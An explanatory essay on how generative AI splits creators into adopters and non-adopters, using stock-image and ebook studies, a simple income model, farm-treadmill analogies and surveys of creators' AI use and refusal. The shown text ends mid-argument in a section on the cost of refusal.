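# Unequal access to generative AI among creators: who gains, who loses, and why

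## Adopters, non-adopters and how their gains and losses are measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video from a short description. Since ChatGPT made it widely known in late 2022, some people who make such works for an audience or for sale have adopted it and others have not. Economists have begun to study how this split affects both groups' incomes and the people who buy from them.

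Two hypothetical sellers, Ines and Tom, offer food pictures on a stock image site, where bloggers, journalists and businesses license ready-made pictures. Ines buys ingredients, arranges lights and uploads a dozen photographs after a day's work. Tom describes dishes to an image generator and has a dozen pictures within an hour. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large site where every picture costs the same and the seller gets 33 percent of the net price. When a subscriber pays $30 a month for ten pictures, each one earns its maker about $1. Tom therefore cannot undercut Ines, nor can she charge extra for having cooked the dish. But his arrival can change how often buyers pick her pictures, and whether they find something better than they would have without him.

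Ines may also have helped to build Tom's generator without knowing it. Developers train such a model on an enormous number of existing works, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. According to Lutes (2025), in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a volume from the US Copyright Office, nobody has found a practical way to trace a given output back to one photograph. Lutes adds that the technology affects copyright holders in two ways, because developers train models on their works and the output can then compete with those works. If Ines starts using a generator herself, she is a user of the tool, a competitor of its output and possibly a source of its training data, and her gains in one role may not make up for her losses in another.

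A *creator* is a person or small firm that makes images, text, music or similar works for an audience or for sale. An *adopter* is a creator who uses generative AI to make the works they offer, and a *non-adopter* is one who does not, because they lack access or skill or choose not to. *Access* means the practical ability to use a tool, which depends on its price, the creator's location, language and skill, and the rules of platforms and clients. An *incumbent* is a creator who was active in a market before the tool arrived, whether or not they later adopt it. A *training-data contributor* is a creator whose works a developer used to train a generative model, with or without asking.

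Some creators gain from generative AI while others lose, which a headline can easily hide. Waikar's (2025) article on Goldberg and Lam's research is titled *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, but Tom also sells on the artists' side of the market, and Waikar writes that some sellers who adopted the tools may be selling more than before.

### Market expansion and business stealing

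Some of Tom's buyers would otherwise have licensed one of Ines's pictures. Economists call this *business stealing*, which means winning sales from another seller without adding to total spending. The term doesn't imply anything illegal. Other buyers would have gone without a picture or never come to the site. Their purchases are part of *market expansion*, which is growth in total spending or use because works are cheaper, more numerous or better suited to buyers. An example from music in Lutes's volume shows the difference. A recording artist who can afford a songwriter may use an AI-made song instead, and the songwriter loses a fee. Another artist, who could never have paid a songwriter, may now make a record that would not otherwise exist, and no songwriter loses income.

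*Crowding out* means that non-adopters produce less, earn less or leave because of AI-made works. *Dilution* is a fall in income per work because the number of works grows faster than the money or attention available for them. It can happen even if the new works are poor. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) describes self-published genre fiction on Amazon, where books with substantial AI text sold little on average but were numerous enough to affect the whole market.

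Both forces can be strong in the same market. The stock image site that Goldberg and Lam studied began to admit labelled AI images in December 2022. In their newest estimates, from an abstract for the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), total sales rose by 82 percent and sales of non-AI images fell by 28 percent. So for every 100 sales the market would otherwise have had, there were about 182, of which 72 were non-AI images and 110 were AI images. By this calculation, 82 of the 110 AI image sales were expansion and 28 replaced sales by people like Ines. These proportions are rough, because each percentage is a separate estimate.

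It is tempting to conclude that a newcomer who makes a profit must be doing some good. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, showed why this does not follow. For a market of identical products, they wrote the effect of one more firm on everybody's combined gains as

entrant's profit + (number of firms) × (price − marginal cost) × (change in each firm's output)

where marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. If existing firms sell less when a new one arrives, the last factor is negative, and the entrant's profit overstates the benefit. The bias can be large. In their simplest example, a market in which three firms would be ideal attracts seven, and one in which eight would be ideal attracts twenty-six.

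Pictures and novels differ from one another, however, and with varied products there is also a positive term, because a new firm adds variety that buyers value and that it cannot fully charge for. There can be too many sellers or too few, depending on which term is larger. Mankiw and Whinston also proved that the harm from having the wrong number of firms vanishes as set-up costs approach zero, provided that competition drives prices towards marginal cost. Generators cut set-up costs, but the stock image site kept its uniform price when it let AI images in, so this result probably does not apply there.

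### Adding up the gains

To weigh Ines's loss against everyone else's gain, economists put all of them in dollars. *Consumer surplus* is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid. A blogger who would have given $4 for a picture and pays $3 has a surplus of $1, which appears in nobody's accounts. The amounts can dwarf sales. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes, estimated that Americans drew about $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI tools in 2024, when the main suppliers' US revenue from those tools was about $7 billion. (That figure concerns people who use the tools, like Tom, and leaves out the people who buy his pictures.)

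Creators' gains are their income minus their costs, and a platform's gain is its profit. *Total surplus* adds the gains of buyers, creators and platforms, regardless of who receives them. Payments between these parties cancel out, because a dollar the site pays Ines lowers its profit and raises her income by the same amount. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum in a theoretical model of a creative marketplace.

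In this invented example, each use of a picture is a separate $3 purchase, with $1 going to the seller and $2 to the site. Before Tom arrives, buyers use Ines's pictures 100 times a month. Each use is worth $4 to them, and her costs are $40. Then Tom sells 90 uses at a cost of $10. Thirty go to buyers who switch from Ines because they like his pictures slightly better, and who value each use at $4.50. The other sixty go to buyers who would otherwise have bought nothing, and who value each use at $3.50.

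| Monthly gain | Before Tom | After Tom | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, income minus costs | $60 | $30 | −$30 |
| Tom, income minus costs | $0 | $80 | +$80 |
| The site's profit | $200 | $320 | +$120 |
| Buyers' consumer surplus | $100 | $145 | +$45 |
| Total surplus | $360 | $575 | +$215 |

Total surplus rises by more than half, but Ines loses half her earnings. The winners could repay her $30 with little effect on their own gains, but they are not required to.

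Suppose instead that all 90 of Tom's sales come from Ines and that buyers like his pictures no better than hers. Tom still makes his $80, and the site and the buyers neither gain nor lose. Ines takes in $10 against costs of $40, so she would presumably give up. Total surplus is $10 lower than before, which is what Tom spent on pictures that only replaced hers.

Buyers can also lose. In Luo and colleagues' model, requiring the platform to pay creators for training data raises both creators' earnings and total surplus, but it leaves buyers worse off because the platform responds by charging more for the creators' own works.

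Researchers can't directly observe the most that buyers would have paid, so they have to infer it. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) did this for ebooks on Amazon. They assumed that a book with more readers offers readers more, used a demand model to turn readership into value, and compared the value of all new books with that of the new books in which they detected no AI. They estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus by about 7 percent in 2025, by which time the number of new releases had tripled. The estimate depends on how readily readers would swap one book for another, which they took from earlier work. Other plausible assumptions give estimates from 3.2 to 9.8 percent. In the abstract of a later version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they replace the percentage with "only modestly". The method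 also takes the human-written books as given, so a novel that a discouraged author never wrote would not count as a loss. This may be less of a problem in the ebook market than elsewhere, because Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors released more books after 2023.

### Difference-in-differences

Ines's sales might have fallen even without Tom, for example because advertising budgets shrank or tastes in food photography changed. *Difference-in-differences* deals with this by comparing the change in an exposed group with the change in a similar unexposed group.

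A difference-in-differences estimate compares sales before and after a change in two parts of a site, one that opens to AI images and one that stays closed to them. In a hypothetical example, non-adopters' monthly sales fall from 100 to 80 in the open part and rise from 60 to 70 in the closed part. The estimated effect is −20 − 10 = −30 sales a month. A simple before-and-after comparison would give −20 and miss the growth that the open part should have shared in. The two parts can start at different levels, but they must have followed the same trend before the change for the closed part to be a fair guide to what the open part would have done without it.

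Goldberg and Lam had an unusually good comparison group because the site barred AI images that feature real brands or serve news purposes. They could compare 395 branded search terms, such as "Starbucks", with more than 1,400 others, such as "tennis ball". Before the site changed its policy, buyers had licensed 82 percent of new images in the branded group and only 24 percent in the other, but monthly trends in images, sellers and sales were roughly parallel. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, used the same approach to compare anime images with other genres after an image generator leaked.

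The method's main weakness here is that the tool may also affect the unexposed group. Anyone with a browser can use a generator, whatever a site's rules say. Suppose the closed part would have grown from 60 to 70, but it fell to 55 because some of its customers started making their own pictures. The estimate becomes −20 − (−5) = −15, half the true loss of 30. Goldberg and Lam thought this less likely on the site they studied, because buyers there mainly pay for reliable sourcing and clear copyright. That seems reasonable for buyers such as newspapers, but a little less so for bloggers.

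Creators can also contaminate the comparison, in the opposite direction. If Ines moves ten uploads from the open part to the closed part, uploads fall by 10 in the open part and rise by 10 in the closed part. The estimate is then −20, even though she made as many pictures as before. Many sellers on the site work in several of its markets.

No part of the book market is closed to AI, because authors in every category can use the same chatbots. Reimers and Waldfogel compared the Amazon categories where releases grew fastest with the rest. Their comparison measures the effect of more exposure against less, so it misses any effect the tools had on all categories alike.

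### Uploads, attention, sales and income

Researchers usually can't see a creator's income, which is roughly sales times pay per sale, minus costs. Most of the evidence is instead about how many works creators upload, how much attention these get in views, bookmarks or ratings, or how many they sell.

Uploads, sales and the number of active artists can change by quite different amounts. In Goldberg and Lam's newest estimates, uploads of non-AI images fell by 15 percent while sales of them fell by 28 percent, so counting only uploads would capture about half the decline in sales. The number of active non-AI artists fell by 29 percent, nearly the same as sales, which suggests that those who stayed may have sold about as much each as before. This is uncertain because the figures track types of image and provide little information about individual people. A photographer who switches to a generator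 may drop out of the non-AI count without losing any income.

Goldberg and Lam's measure of sales is also limited. They could see whether anyone had ever licensed an image, but not how many times. Nobody had licensed 73 percent of the images. Buyers of stock images prize novelty, so most images that sell probably sell once, but the few that sell repeatedly could matter a great deal to their creators.

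Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used uploads and bookmarks to study Pixiv, a site where illustrators post their drawings. Neither measures income. An illustrator might post less because she is discouraged or because she is busy with paid commissions.

Reimers and Waldfogel could not see book sales, so they used the number of reader ratings instead, after checking on a separate set of ebooks that ratings and sales are closely correlated. But two authors with equal sales could earn very different amounts because prices differ. In the study's sample, books with detected AI text had an average price of $7.93, compared with $16.53 for books without it. Sales also don't account for how many hours each author spent writing.

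## A simple model of who gains and who loses

Researchers rarely see creators' incomes, but we can calculate them in an invented market. Suppose 100 creators each offer 10 works on a site where buyers spend $10,000 in total. The site divides all of the money equally among the 1,000 works, so each work brings in $10 and each creator earns $100.

Then 20 of the creators adopt a generator and triple their output to 30 works each, while the other 80 carry on as before. The site now holds 80 × 10 + 20 × 30 = 1,400 works. If buyers still spend $10,000, each work brings in about $7.14, so a non-adopter's income falls to about $71 and an adopter's rises to about $214. The 80 non-adopters lose about $2,286 in total, and the 20 adopters gain the same amount. The adopters' entire gain is business stealing, and the fall from $10 to $7.14 per work is dilution.

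Non-adopters earn $100 again only if each work brings in $10, which requires total spending of $14,000. Adopters would then earn $300. If spending rises above $10,000 but stays below $14,000, the market grows while non-adopters still lose income, as seems to have happened on the stock image site Goldberg and Lam studied.

### The general rule

If a share *a* of creators adopts, each adopter's output multiplies by *m* and total spending multiplies by *g*, then incomes change by these factors:

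non-adopter: g / (1 + a(m − 1))

adopter: m × g / (1 + a(m − 1)), less the cost of the tool

The denominator is the factor by which the number of works grows. Non-adopters still supply 1 − a of the old total and adopters now supply a × m, which adds up to 1 + a(m − 1). In the example, that is 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4. Non-adopters lose whenever spending grows by a smaller factor than this.

When output triples (m = 3), incomes depend heavily on how many others have adopted the tool. The first two income columns hold spending at $10,000 and exclude the cost of the tool.

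| Number of adopters | Non-adopter earns | Adopter earns | Spending at which non-adopters earn $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $98 | $294 | $10,200 |
| 20 | $71 | $214 | $14,000 |
| 50 | $50 | $150 | $20,000 |
| 80 | $38 | $115 | $26,000 |
| 100 | – | $100 | – |

A single adopter gains a lot and hardly hurts anyone else. By the time 80 creators have adopted the tool, non-adopters have lost more than half their income, and adopters are only slightly better off than when nobody had it.

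The quantity *m* is hard to estimate. The example assumes an AI-made picture is as likely to sell as any other, but often it isn't. If buyers choose an AI-made work half as often as a handmade one, an adopter's 30 works count as 15, and *m* is 1.5 instead of 3. Non-adopters then earn $91 and adopters $136. If buyers choose AI-made works only a tenth as often, an adopter who replaced 10 handmade works with 30 generated ones would have the equivalent of 3 handmade works and earn about $35. They would do better to keep the 10 handmade works and add 20 generated ones, which makes *m* 1.2 and leaves non-adopters with $96.

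So *m* should count works weighted by how much buyers choose them. A raw count of uploads can greatly exaggerate the harm in markets such as Amazon's self-published fiction, where books with a lot of AI text sell little on average. It can also understate the harm if the generated works suit buyers better than the old ones did.

### The treadmill

When all 100 creators adopt, the site holds 3,000 works worth $3.33 each, and everybody earns $100 again. If the tool costs $20, everybody keeps $80, less than before the tool existed. Giving up the tool doesn't help, because a creator who went back to 10 works while the other 99 made 30 each would earn about $34. For the same reason, a sole supplier could charge up to $66 for the tool and all 100 would still buy it. Competition between suppliers would presumably push the price well below that.

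In 1958 the American economist Willard Cochrane described a version of this problem in farming, which he called a treadmill. *The agricultural treadmill* (Hansen, 2019) sets out the steps. A few farmers adopt a method that lowers their costs, and they profit because the price of the crop has not yet fallen. Other farmers copy them, output rises and the price falls, which wipes out the early advantage. Farmers who adopt late get the lower price without having had the extra profit. Consumers get cheaper food, and the process repeats when another new method arrives.

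Hansen gives two reasons why the pressure on farmers persists even though they could leave farming. Many farm assets are worth little in any other industry, so they stay in use when returns are poor. Moving into a profitable line of farming is also fairly easy, so good returns attract competitors. Drawing skills built over years are similarly hard to sell elsewhere, and image generators make entry even easier.

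The evidence for the treadmill is suggestive. Hansen shows that US wheat yields rose over the long run while the real price of wheat fell, but concedes that it is difficult to prove that higher yields caused this, because many things affect food prices. Carolan, one of the critics Hansen cites, objected that the theory assumes limited growth in consumption, although biofuels and livestock take a growing share of the harvest. This objection concerns *g*, because everyone can adopt the new technology and still gain if spending grows fast enough.

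Farmers may not even keep the gains that do reach the farm. In *An Essay on Farm Income*, Levins (2001) imagined an acre of corn that brings in $300 and costs $200 to grow, leaving $100 for the farmer and the landlord to divide. One farmer offers $10 in rent. Another, willing to live on less, offers $20, and bidding continues until the landlord gets $80 and the farmer keeps $20. According to Levins, net farm income in the United States grew less than threefold between 1951 and 1997, while the income of non-farm landlords grew tenfold. Creators don't rent land, but they need a platform to sell on, and adopters also need a tool. A dominant platform or toolmaker could be in much the same position as the landlord.

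### Farmers who could not adopt

The 80 non-adopters most resemble farmers who had no access to a new technology that others could use. In an analysis of this case by Evenson, a Yale economist, the price falls for both groups when the farmers with access expand their output. Those without access have the same costs as before, so they sell less at a lower price and their incomes fall. The other farmers may gain, depending on whether their costs fall by more than the price.

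Access to better crops depended largely on location, because breeders have to adapt a variety to local soil, climate and diseases. *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001) gives the example of hybrid corn, which farmers in Alabama first planted about 20 years after farmers in Iowa. The Iowa varieties were no use in Alabama, and nobody had yet bred suitable ones. Meanwhile, costs in other states fell, the price of corn fell with them, and Alabama farmers lost money.

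Sub-Saharan Africa waited longer to benefit from the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties through developing countries from the 1960s onwards. Research programmes tried to save time in Africa by bringing in varieties from Asia and Latin America, but few suited local conditions. Evenson estimates that in the 1960s and 1970s African farmers got only about a tenth as much yield growth from improved varieties as Asian farmers did.

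Consumers gained a great deal. Evenson and Gollin used a model of world food markets to simulate what would have happened if crop breeding had produced no gains in developing countries after 1965. In their simulation, food crops would have cost 35 to 66 percent more in 1999, and the share of young children in those countries who were malnourished would have been 6 to 8 percentage points higher. In a later summary, *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, they wrote that farmers benefited only where their costs fell by more than prices did.

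This evidence strongly supports the basic mechanism, in which a technology helps its users and the public while hurting producers who lack it. But farming is an imperfect guide to creative work. People can only eat so much, so cheaper grain does not raise purchases by much, and total spending on it may fall. Demand for pictures or songs can grow more when prices drop. One farm's wheat is also much like another's, whereas readers may want a novel by a particular author. And on a site with uniform prices, creators who don't use AI lose by selling less often, even though the price doesn't fall.

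The reasons for not adopting differ too. Alabama farmers would have planted good hybrids if anyone had offered them. Some illustrators have easy access to a generator but refuse to use it, and others work for clients who forbid it.

Wheat breeders began with large collections of varieties that farmers had selected, so farmers also supplied material for a technology that later lowered the price of their crops. Creators whose work became training data are in a similar position, though a developer may have trained a model on work that one identifiable person made last year.

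### What wider access repairs

Suppose a subsidy or a free version of the tool raises the number of adopters from 20 to 50. The 30 creators who switch each go from $71 to $150. The original 20 adopters each drop from $214 to $150, and the 50 who still don't use the tool each drop from $71 to $50. The total shared by all creators stays at $10,000.

Evenson described a similar race between farming regions. Farmers without access campaign for a public breeding programme of their own. If they succeed, this hurts the farmers who had the advantage, and those farmers then press for more research themselves.

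Wider access can narrow the gap between people who already had the tool and those kept out by price, language or location. Creators who refuse the tool gain nothing from wider access and face more competing works. Wider access also doesn't result in payment for training-data contributors, and it cannot raise everyone's income unless spending rises too.

Earnings can also diverge when everyone has access. If all 100 creators adopt but half of them multiply their weighted output by 5 and the other half by 2, the first group earns $143 each and the second $57. The second group earns less than it did before anyone had the tool, even though its output has doubled.

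### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model's most important omission on the creators' side is time. Suppose 10 handmade works take 10 hours. An adopter could make 30 works in those 10 hours, or make 10 works in a little over three hours and stop. If all 100 creators used AI and stopped at 10 works, each would still earn $100 and have most of the day free, a real gain that income figures don't include. But any one of them could then use the spare hours to make 30 works and earn $294. Although a limit on uploads might prevent this, thousands of strangers probably would not hold back voluntarily.

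Total spending can also shrink, taking *g* below 1, if buyers pay much less per picture without buying many more, or if they start generating their own. With $8,000 of spending and 20 adopters, each non-adopter earns $57 and each adopter earns $171.

Buyers can also gain without spending more. Someone who used to settle for a roughly suitable photograph may now find exactly the right one at the same price, which raises consumer surplus but leaves *g* unchanged. Goldberg and Lam built their model around buyers' search for a suitable picture. A policy based only on creators' incomes would give the buyers' gain no weight.

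The example also keeps the number of creators at 100, although a generator lets people who have never made pictures enter the market. Suppose anyone can produce 30 works for $40, counting both the tool and their time. If the market starts with 20 adopters, newcomers keep joining until the next one would earn less than $40, which happens after about 200 have joined. The site then holds about 7,500 works, and each remaining non-adopter earns about $13. Together, the newcomers have spent about $8,100 in money and time to win shares of $10,000 that buyers would have spent anyway.

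This is the excess entry that Mankiw and Whinston analysed. Whether the $8,100 is wasted depends on how much variety buyers gain. If the extra 6,100 works are near-copies of the first 1,400, nearly all of the $8,100 is wasted. If they include many pictures that buyers wanted and could not find, the newcomers may be worth their cost, although the non-adopter on $13 is still no better off.

Finally, some buyers may want a work because a person made it. If they account for a quarter of spending and buy only from non-adopters, while the rest of the money spreads over all 1,400 works as before, non-adopters earn about $85 instead of $71. For non-adopters to earn $100 again, these buyers would have to account for slightly more than half of all spending and be able to tell reliably which works people had made.

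Organic farming offers a rough comparison, because organic farmers also hope to earn a premium for how they produce. Hansen concluded that it had not freed Danish farmers from the treadmill. Between 2000 and 2019, the prices farmers received for organic milk and eggs fell almost exactly as conventional prices did. One reason Hansen gives is that other farmers can convert whenever organic production pays better. Adopters could likewise return to working by hand, or falsely claim to, if buyers paid enough for it. Still, a novelist with loyal readers is harder to replace than an organic dairy, so I expect working by hand for a premium to work better for established creators than for unknown ones.

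### Human creators as rivals and as training data

So far, a fixed number of creators have adopted generative AI, and the rest have kept making 10 works however little they earn. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets creators decide how much to make. It starts from the Tullock contest, in which each contestant's share of a prize equals their share of the total effort. The 100-creator example uses the same rule, but its prize is money, while the paper's is audience attention.

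In their model, the AI's strength depends on human work. If human creators together produce an amount *s*, counting both quantity and quality, the AI produces

A = α × s^β

where α measures how efficiently it uses training data and β, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly it improves with more. When the AI is a separate competitor, a person who produces *x* gets a share x / (s + A) of the audience. Producing more becomes steadily more costly, and some people are more efficient than others.

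Yao and colleagues proved that this contest has exactly one equilibrium if the AI gains from extra human work at least as fast as the audience does. In an equilibrium, no creator could do better by changing only their own choice. In a large market, the AI reduces the amount of human work but doesn't eliminate it.

Yao and colleagues then made the AI free to everyone, so each creator could either use it or work by hand. With a single topic, there is an equilibrium in which the least efficient creators switch to AI. If the number of creators grows faster than the audience, only the few most efficient still work by hand. In simulations, a stronger AI lowered the total income of the people working by hand but raised their average income, sometimes above that of the AI users. They attribute the higher average to reduced competition. But an average also rises when the lowest earners leave the group,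 even if nobody who remains earns more, so the result does not predict what any particular non-adopter would earn.

With several topics, there may be no equilibrium. In one example, a creator switches to AI, and a rival responds by producing less. The AI then has less to learn from and gets worse, so the first creator goes back to working by hand. The rival then finds it worthwhile to switch, and the cycle starts again.

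Two assumptions affect these results in opposite directions. The first is that the size of the audience depends only on human work, so AI-made works can take attention but never attract new people. This rules out the kind of expansion that occurred on the stock image site. The second is that the AI weakens as soon as people produce less, which protects human creators, whereas real developers can keep using works they have already collected. The model also assumes that nobody pays for training data, while in Luo and colleagues' model the platform does.

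*How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) makes a bleaker prediction. In its model, human work on each topic eventually stops, and the best a creator can do is delay this and earn as much as possible before the AI catches up.

### The "middle-class hollow"

Creators also differ in the quality of what they make, and a generator may hurt those in the middle most. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) assumes that a person's skill sets the quality of their handmade work, and that the cost of making it rises with the square of its quality. In the model, AI is far cheaper and requires no skill, but it cannot exceed a certain quality. Buyers differ in how much they care about quality.

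Suppose, as an invented example, that AI can make work of quality 65 out of 100, which sells for $11 and costs $1 to make, a profit of $10. Someone who can reach 70 by hand could sell their work for $13, but it would cost $8 to make, so they would earn more by using AI despite the lower quality. Someone who can reach 95 sells their work for $30 at a cost of about $15, so they keep working by hand. As a result, nobody offers work slightly better than what AI can make, a gap that Zhang and Zhang call the "middle-class hollow". The AI users below the gap all offer the same quality. In Zhang and Zhang's general result, the least skilled creators leave the market altogether.

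They quantify this with a simulated market in which AI costs 5 percent as much as human work and reaches 65 percent of its quality. The price of human work fell from 2.32 to 2.00 units, and its share of potential buyers fell from 14.4 to 12.8 percent. Another 35.4 percent bought AI-made works, and consumer surplus more than quadrupled. Multiplying prices by market shares shows that total spending nearly doubled while spending on human work fell by about 23 percent. The 100-creator example shows the same pattern when *g* is large but not large enough.

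A second simulation followed 50 human creators over 200 periods. Nearly all had disappeared by around period 50, and their number later settled at about 18 percent of the original group. The survivors had shifted from technical skill towards creative skill.

These figures come from a model, not from market data. Zhang and Zhang searched for settings under which some human creators survived and others did not, so the 18 percent partly results from that search. They also report that the average price fell by 72 percent, but their own prices and market shares imply a fall of about 42 percent. The reasoning behind the hollow is more convincing than the numbers.

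In Zhang and Zhang's model, unlike in the 100-creator example, every AI-made work makes the market harder to search, including for buyers who only want human work. AI users don't bear the harm this does to buyers, so there can be too many AI-made works, much as there can be too many newcomers in the excess-entry example. More AI always raises total surplus in the model if buyers mind the clutter only a little, but if they mind it a lot, total surplus rises at first and then falls. Zhang and Zhang suggest a tax on the volume of AI-made works, or a label that certifies human authorship so that buyers can avoid the clutter.

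The position of the gap also depends on the maximum quality AI can reach. If that maximum rises, the gap moves up the range, and some creators who were above it will earn more by switching to AI. Generators have improved quickly, so a creator just above the gap today may not stay there.

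## Who uses generative AI, who does not, and what users gain

In the 100-creator example, a non-adopter's loss depends on how many others adopt and how much the tool multiplies adopters' output. Estimates of how many creators use AI range from 15 to 87 percent, largely because the surveys reached very different people.

ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026) brings together surveys by music software companies and by rights societies, which collect royalties for songwriters. The companies mostly surveyed their own customers and found far more AI users than the rights societies did. For writers, *How Authors Are Thinking About AI* comes from BookBub, a book promotion company, and the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* (2025) covers novelists, nine in ten of whom have traditional publishers. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026),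 in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed illustrators, designers, animators and other people who earn money from visual art.

| Who answered | Number | Share who use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Users of LANDR's music software, late 2025 | 1,241 | 87% |
| Musicians, about 80% of them recruited through the Moises app | 1,525 | 67% |
| Finnish rights society survey | 1,108 | 47% |
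| Mostly self-published authors | 1,229 | 45% |
| Australian and New Zealand rights society survey, 2024 | 4,274 | 38% |
| Spanish rights society survey | 1,257 | 34% |
| Published UK novelists, early 2025 | 258 | 33% |
| Professional visual artists, late 2025 | 378 | 15% |

Many of these users are not adopters, because they don't use AI to make the works they offer. About 20 percent of the novelists use it to look up facts, and about 8 percent to edit text they wrote without it. Some of the musicians use it only to separate the vocals from the backing in an existing recording.

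However, adopters can produce a much larger share of the works than their share of creators. In the 100-creator example, 20 adopters made 43 percent of the works. Reimers and Waldfogel detected AI text in more than half of the new books of 2025, a larger share than the percentage of authors who used AI in either survey.

Makridis reports in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* that, in a broader sample, about one in four Americans in artistic occupations use AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall.

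### Gaps by gender, income and country

Women use generative AI less than men in nearly every region, sector and occupation, according to *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), which combines 18 studies of more than 140,000 people. Accounts of this research put the gap at 20 percent (eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*) or 24.6 percent (ggd.world's *Are women missing out on AI*). In Kenya the gap remained even when men and women had the same access, so price and availability can't fully explain it. These figures cover the general public and workers, so the gap among creators may be different.

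Education seems to matter more than income. Daepp and Counts (2024), in *The Emerging AI Divide in the United States*, counted searches for ChatGPT on Microsoft's Bing in the six months after its release. In the tenth of US counties with the most college graduates, about 7.7 of every 10,000 searches were for ChatGPT, compared with 2.8 in the tenth with the fewest. Richer counties also searched more, but they searched less once Daepp and Counts adjusted for education. The data are old and measure curiosity about one tool, so at best they show who started early.

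Comparisons of creators across countries are poor. The rights society figures run from 34 percent in Spain to 47 percent in Finland, but the societies may not have asked the same question. Most of the evidence also comes from rich countries. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) is one exception, reporting a trial with small business owners in Kenya. A third of the participants were already using ChatGPT every week in 2023. But they had answered a Facebook advertisement, and the median participant had a college degree, so they probably had better access than most Kenyans.

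### What keeps creators from using the tools

Price seems to be a modest barrier to using text tools, since anyone with a device and a stable connection can use some of them free, but it is a bigger barrier for people who need a paid version. *Global musicians face the same 'streaming paradox', new study finds* (Prey and de Rijk, 2026) reports that 77 percent of about 1,200 musicians in five countries earn less than €10,000 a year from music. A €20 monthly subscription would cost them at least 2.4 percent of their music income. Creators can avoid subscriptions by running an open image model on their own computer, but they need a powerful enough machine.

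Low income can also push people towards AI. One author told BookBub that they would rather not use AI for images and editing, but could not afford to hire people. Cost was not among the three main reasons non-users gave.

Governments can also block a tool, as Italy did when it temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. Daepp and Counts cite a study that found programmers' code output fell sharply, then rebounded as people found ways around the ban. A ban that lasted for years might have more lasting effects, especially on people who don't know how to get around it or won't break the rules. ggd.world describes a Norwegian study in which bans on AI opened large gender gaps in use.

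Language and payment are harder to assess. Creators can't subscribe if a foreign company won't accept their bank cards, and a model trained mostly on American and European text may give less useful answers elsewhere. The Kenyan trial avoided the payment problem by offering a free assistant through WhatsApp, which nearly 90 percent of Kenyans use. The trial is therefore useful for studying what people do once they have access, but not for counting those who lack it. The survey of visual artists was in English, and 336 of the 372 people who gave a location lived in the United States, Canada or Europe.

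People who have access to generative AI may still lack the skill to benefit from it. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) gave 179 students, most of them engineering undergraduates, three days to learn how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group did better on average in a final exam. The ability to ask precise questions and check the answers predicted who gained most, and students who were weak at this gained little or even lost. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained most. The students rated their own ability to question and check, which makes the result less certain. In image-making, *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared professional artists with laypeople and found that expertise helped.

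Employers and clients can also forbid or require the use of AI. Many creators refuse AI on principle. In a BookBub survey of authors, 48 percent did not use it and did not plan to. Among non-users, 84 percent said it was unethical, most often because developers had trained models on copyrighted books without paying. One wrote that they would consider a model trained only on their own writing or on ethically sourced text. Paying for training data might therefore persuade some of those who refuse AI to use it.

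### Refusal and pressure among 378 visual artists

Jiang and colleagues ran their survey between October 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 35 participants through a convention and trusted artists. The other 343 came from social media and had to show evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio. Three-quarters made their living mainly from art.

Of these artists, 85 percent never used generative AI in their work, and 88 percent never used it to make images. Almost all (99 percent) disliked the technology, and 92 percent disliked it strongly. A few had tried image generators in the early 2020s and stopped because the results were unusable, or because they learned that developers had used artists' work without permission. One illustrator stopped using Adobe's software, fearing that the company would train models on clients' work.

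Artists who refused to use AI still encountered it in their work. Some 45 percent saw AI-made images in their practice every day, and some clients supplied generated pictures for an artist to develop. About a third of respondents said their bosses or clients encouraged AI, about a third said they discouraged it, and 32 percent reported neither. Encouragement came mostly from formal employers hoping to work faster. One artist's former boss had said that employees had to embrace AI if they wanted a future at the company. Freelancers more often had clients who discouraged it because they worried about copyright, quality or reputation. One illustrator wrote that "being caught with AI art is a death sentence" in any serious field.

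A third of the artists faced shorter deadlines, while 65 percent saw no change. Viewers had also begun to suspect that non-adopters' handmade pictures were AI-generated, so one artist now records the making of most pieces as proof.

The survey recruited artists through other artists, and the invitation described it as a study of AI's impact on the workplace, which may have attracted people with strong objections. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to represent all professionals. Adobe, which sells AI tools, got very different answers. Its report *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) describes a "pragmatic middle" of 41 percent of creatives, 86 percent of whom say AI has been positive for their work. The first survey's 85 percent refusal rate probably applies to artists' communities where opposition is common, and would be far too high for commercial design as a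 whole.

### What refusal costs

An economist might say that people who refuse a profitable tool show that they prefer life without it. In the 100-creator example with 20 adopters, a non-adopter earns $71 and would earn about $211 if she adopted AI. By this reasoning, if she turns down the extra $140, working by hand must be worth more than that to her.

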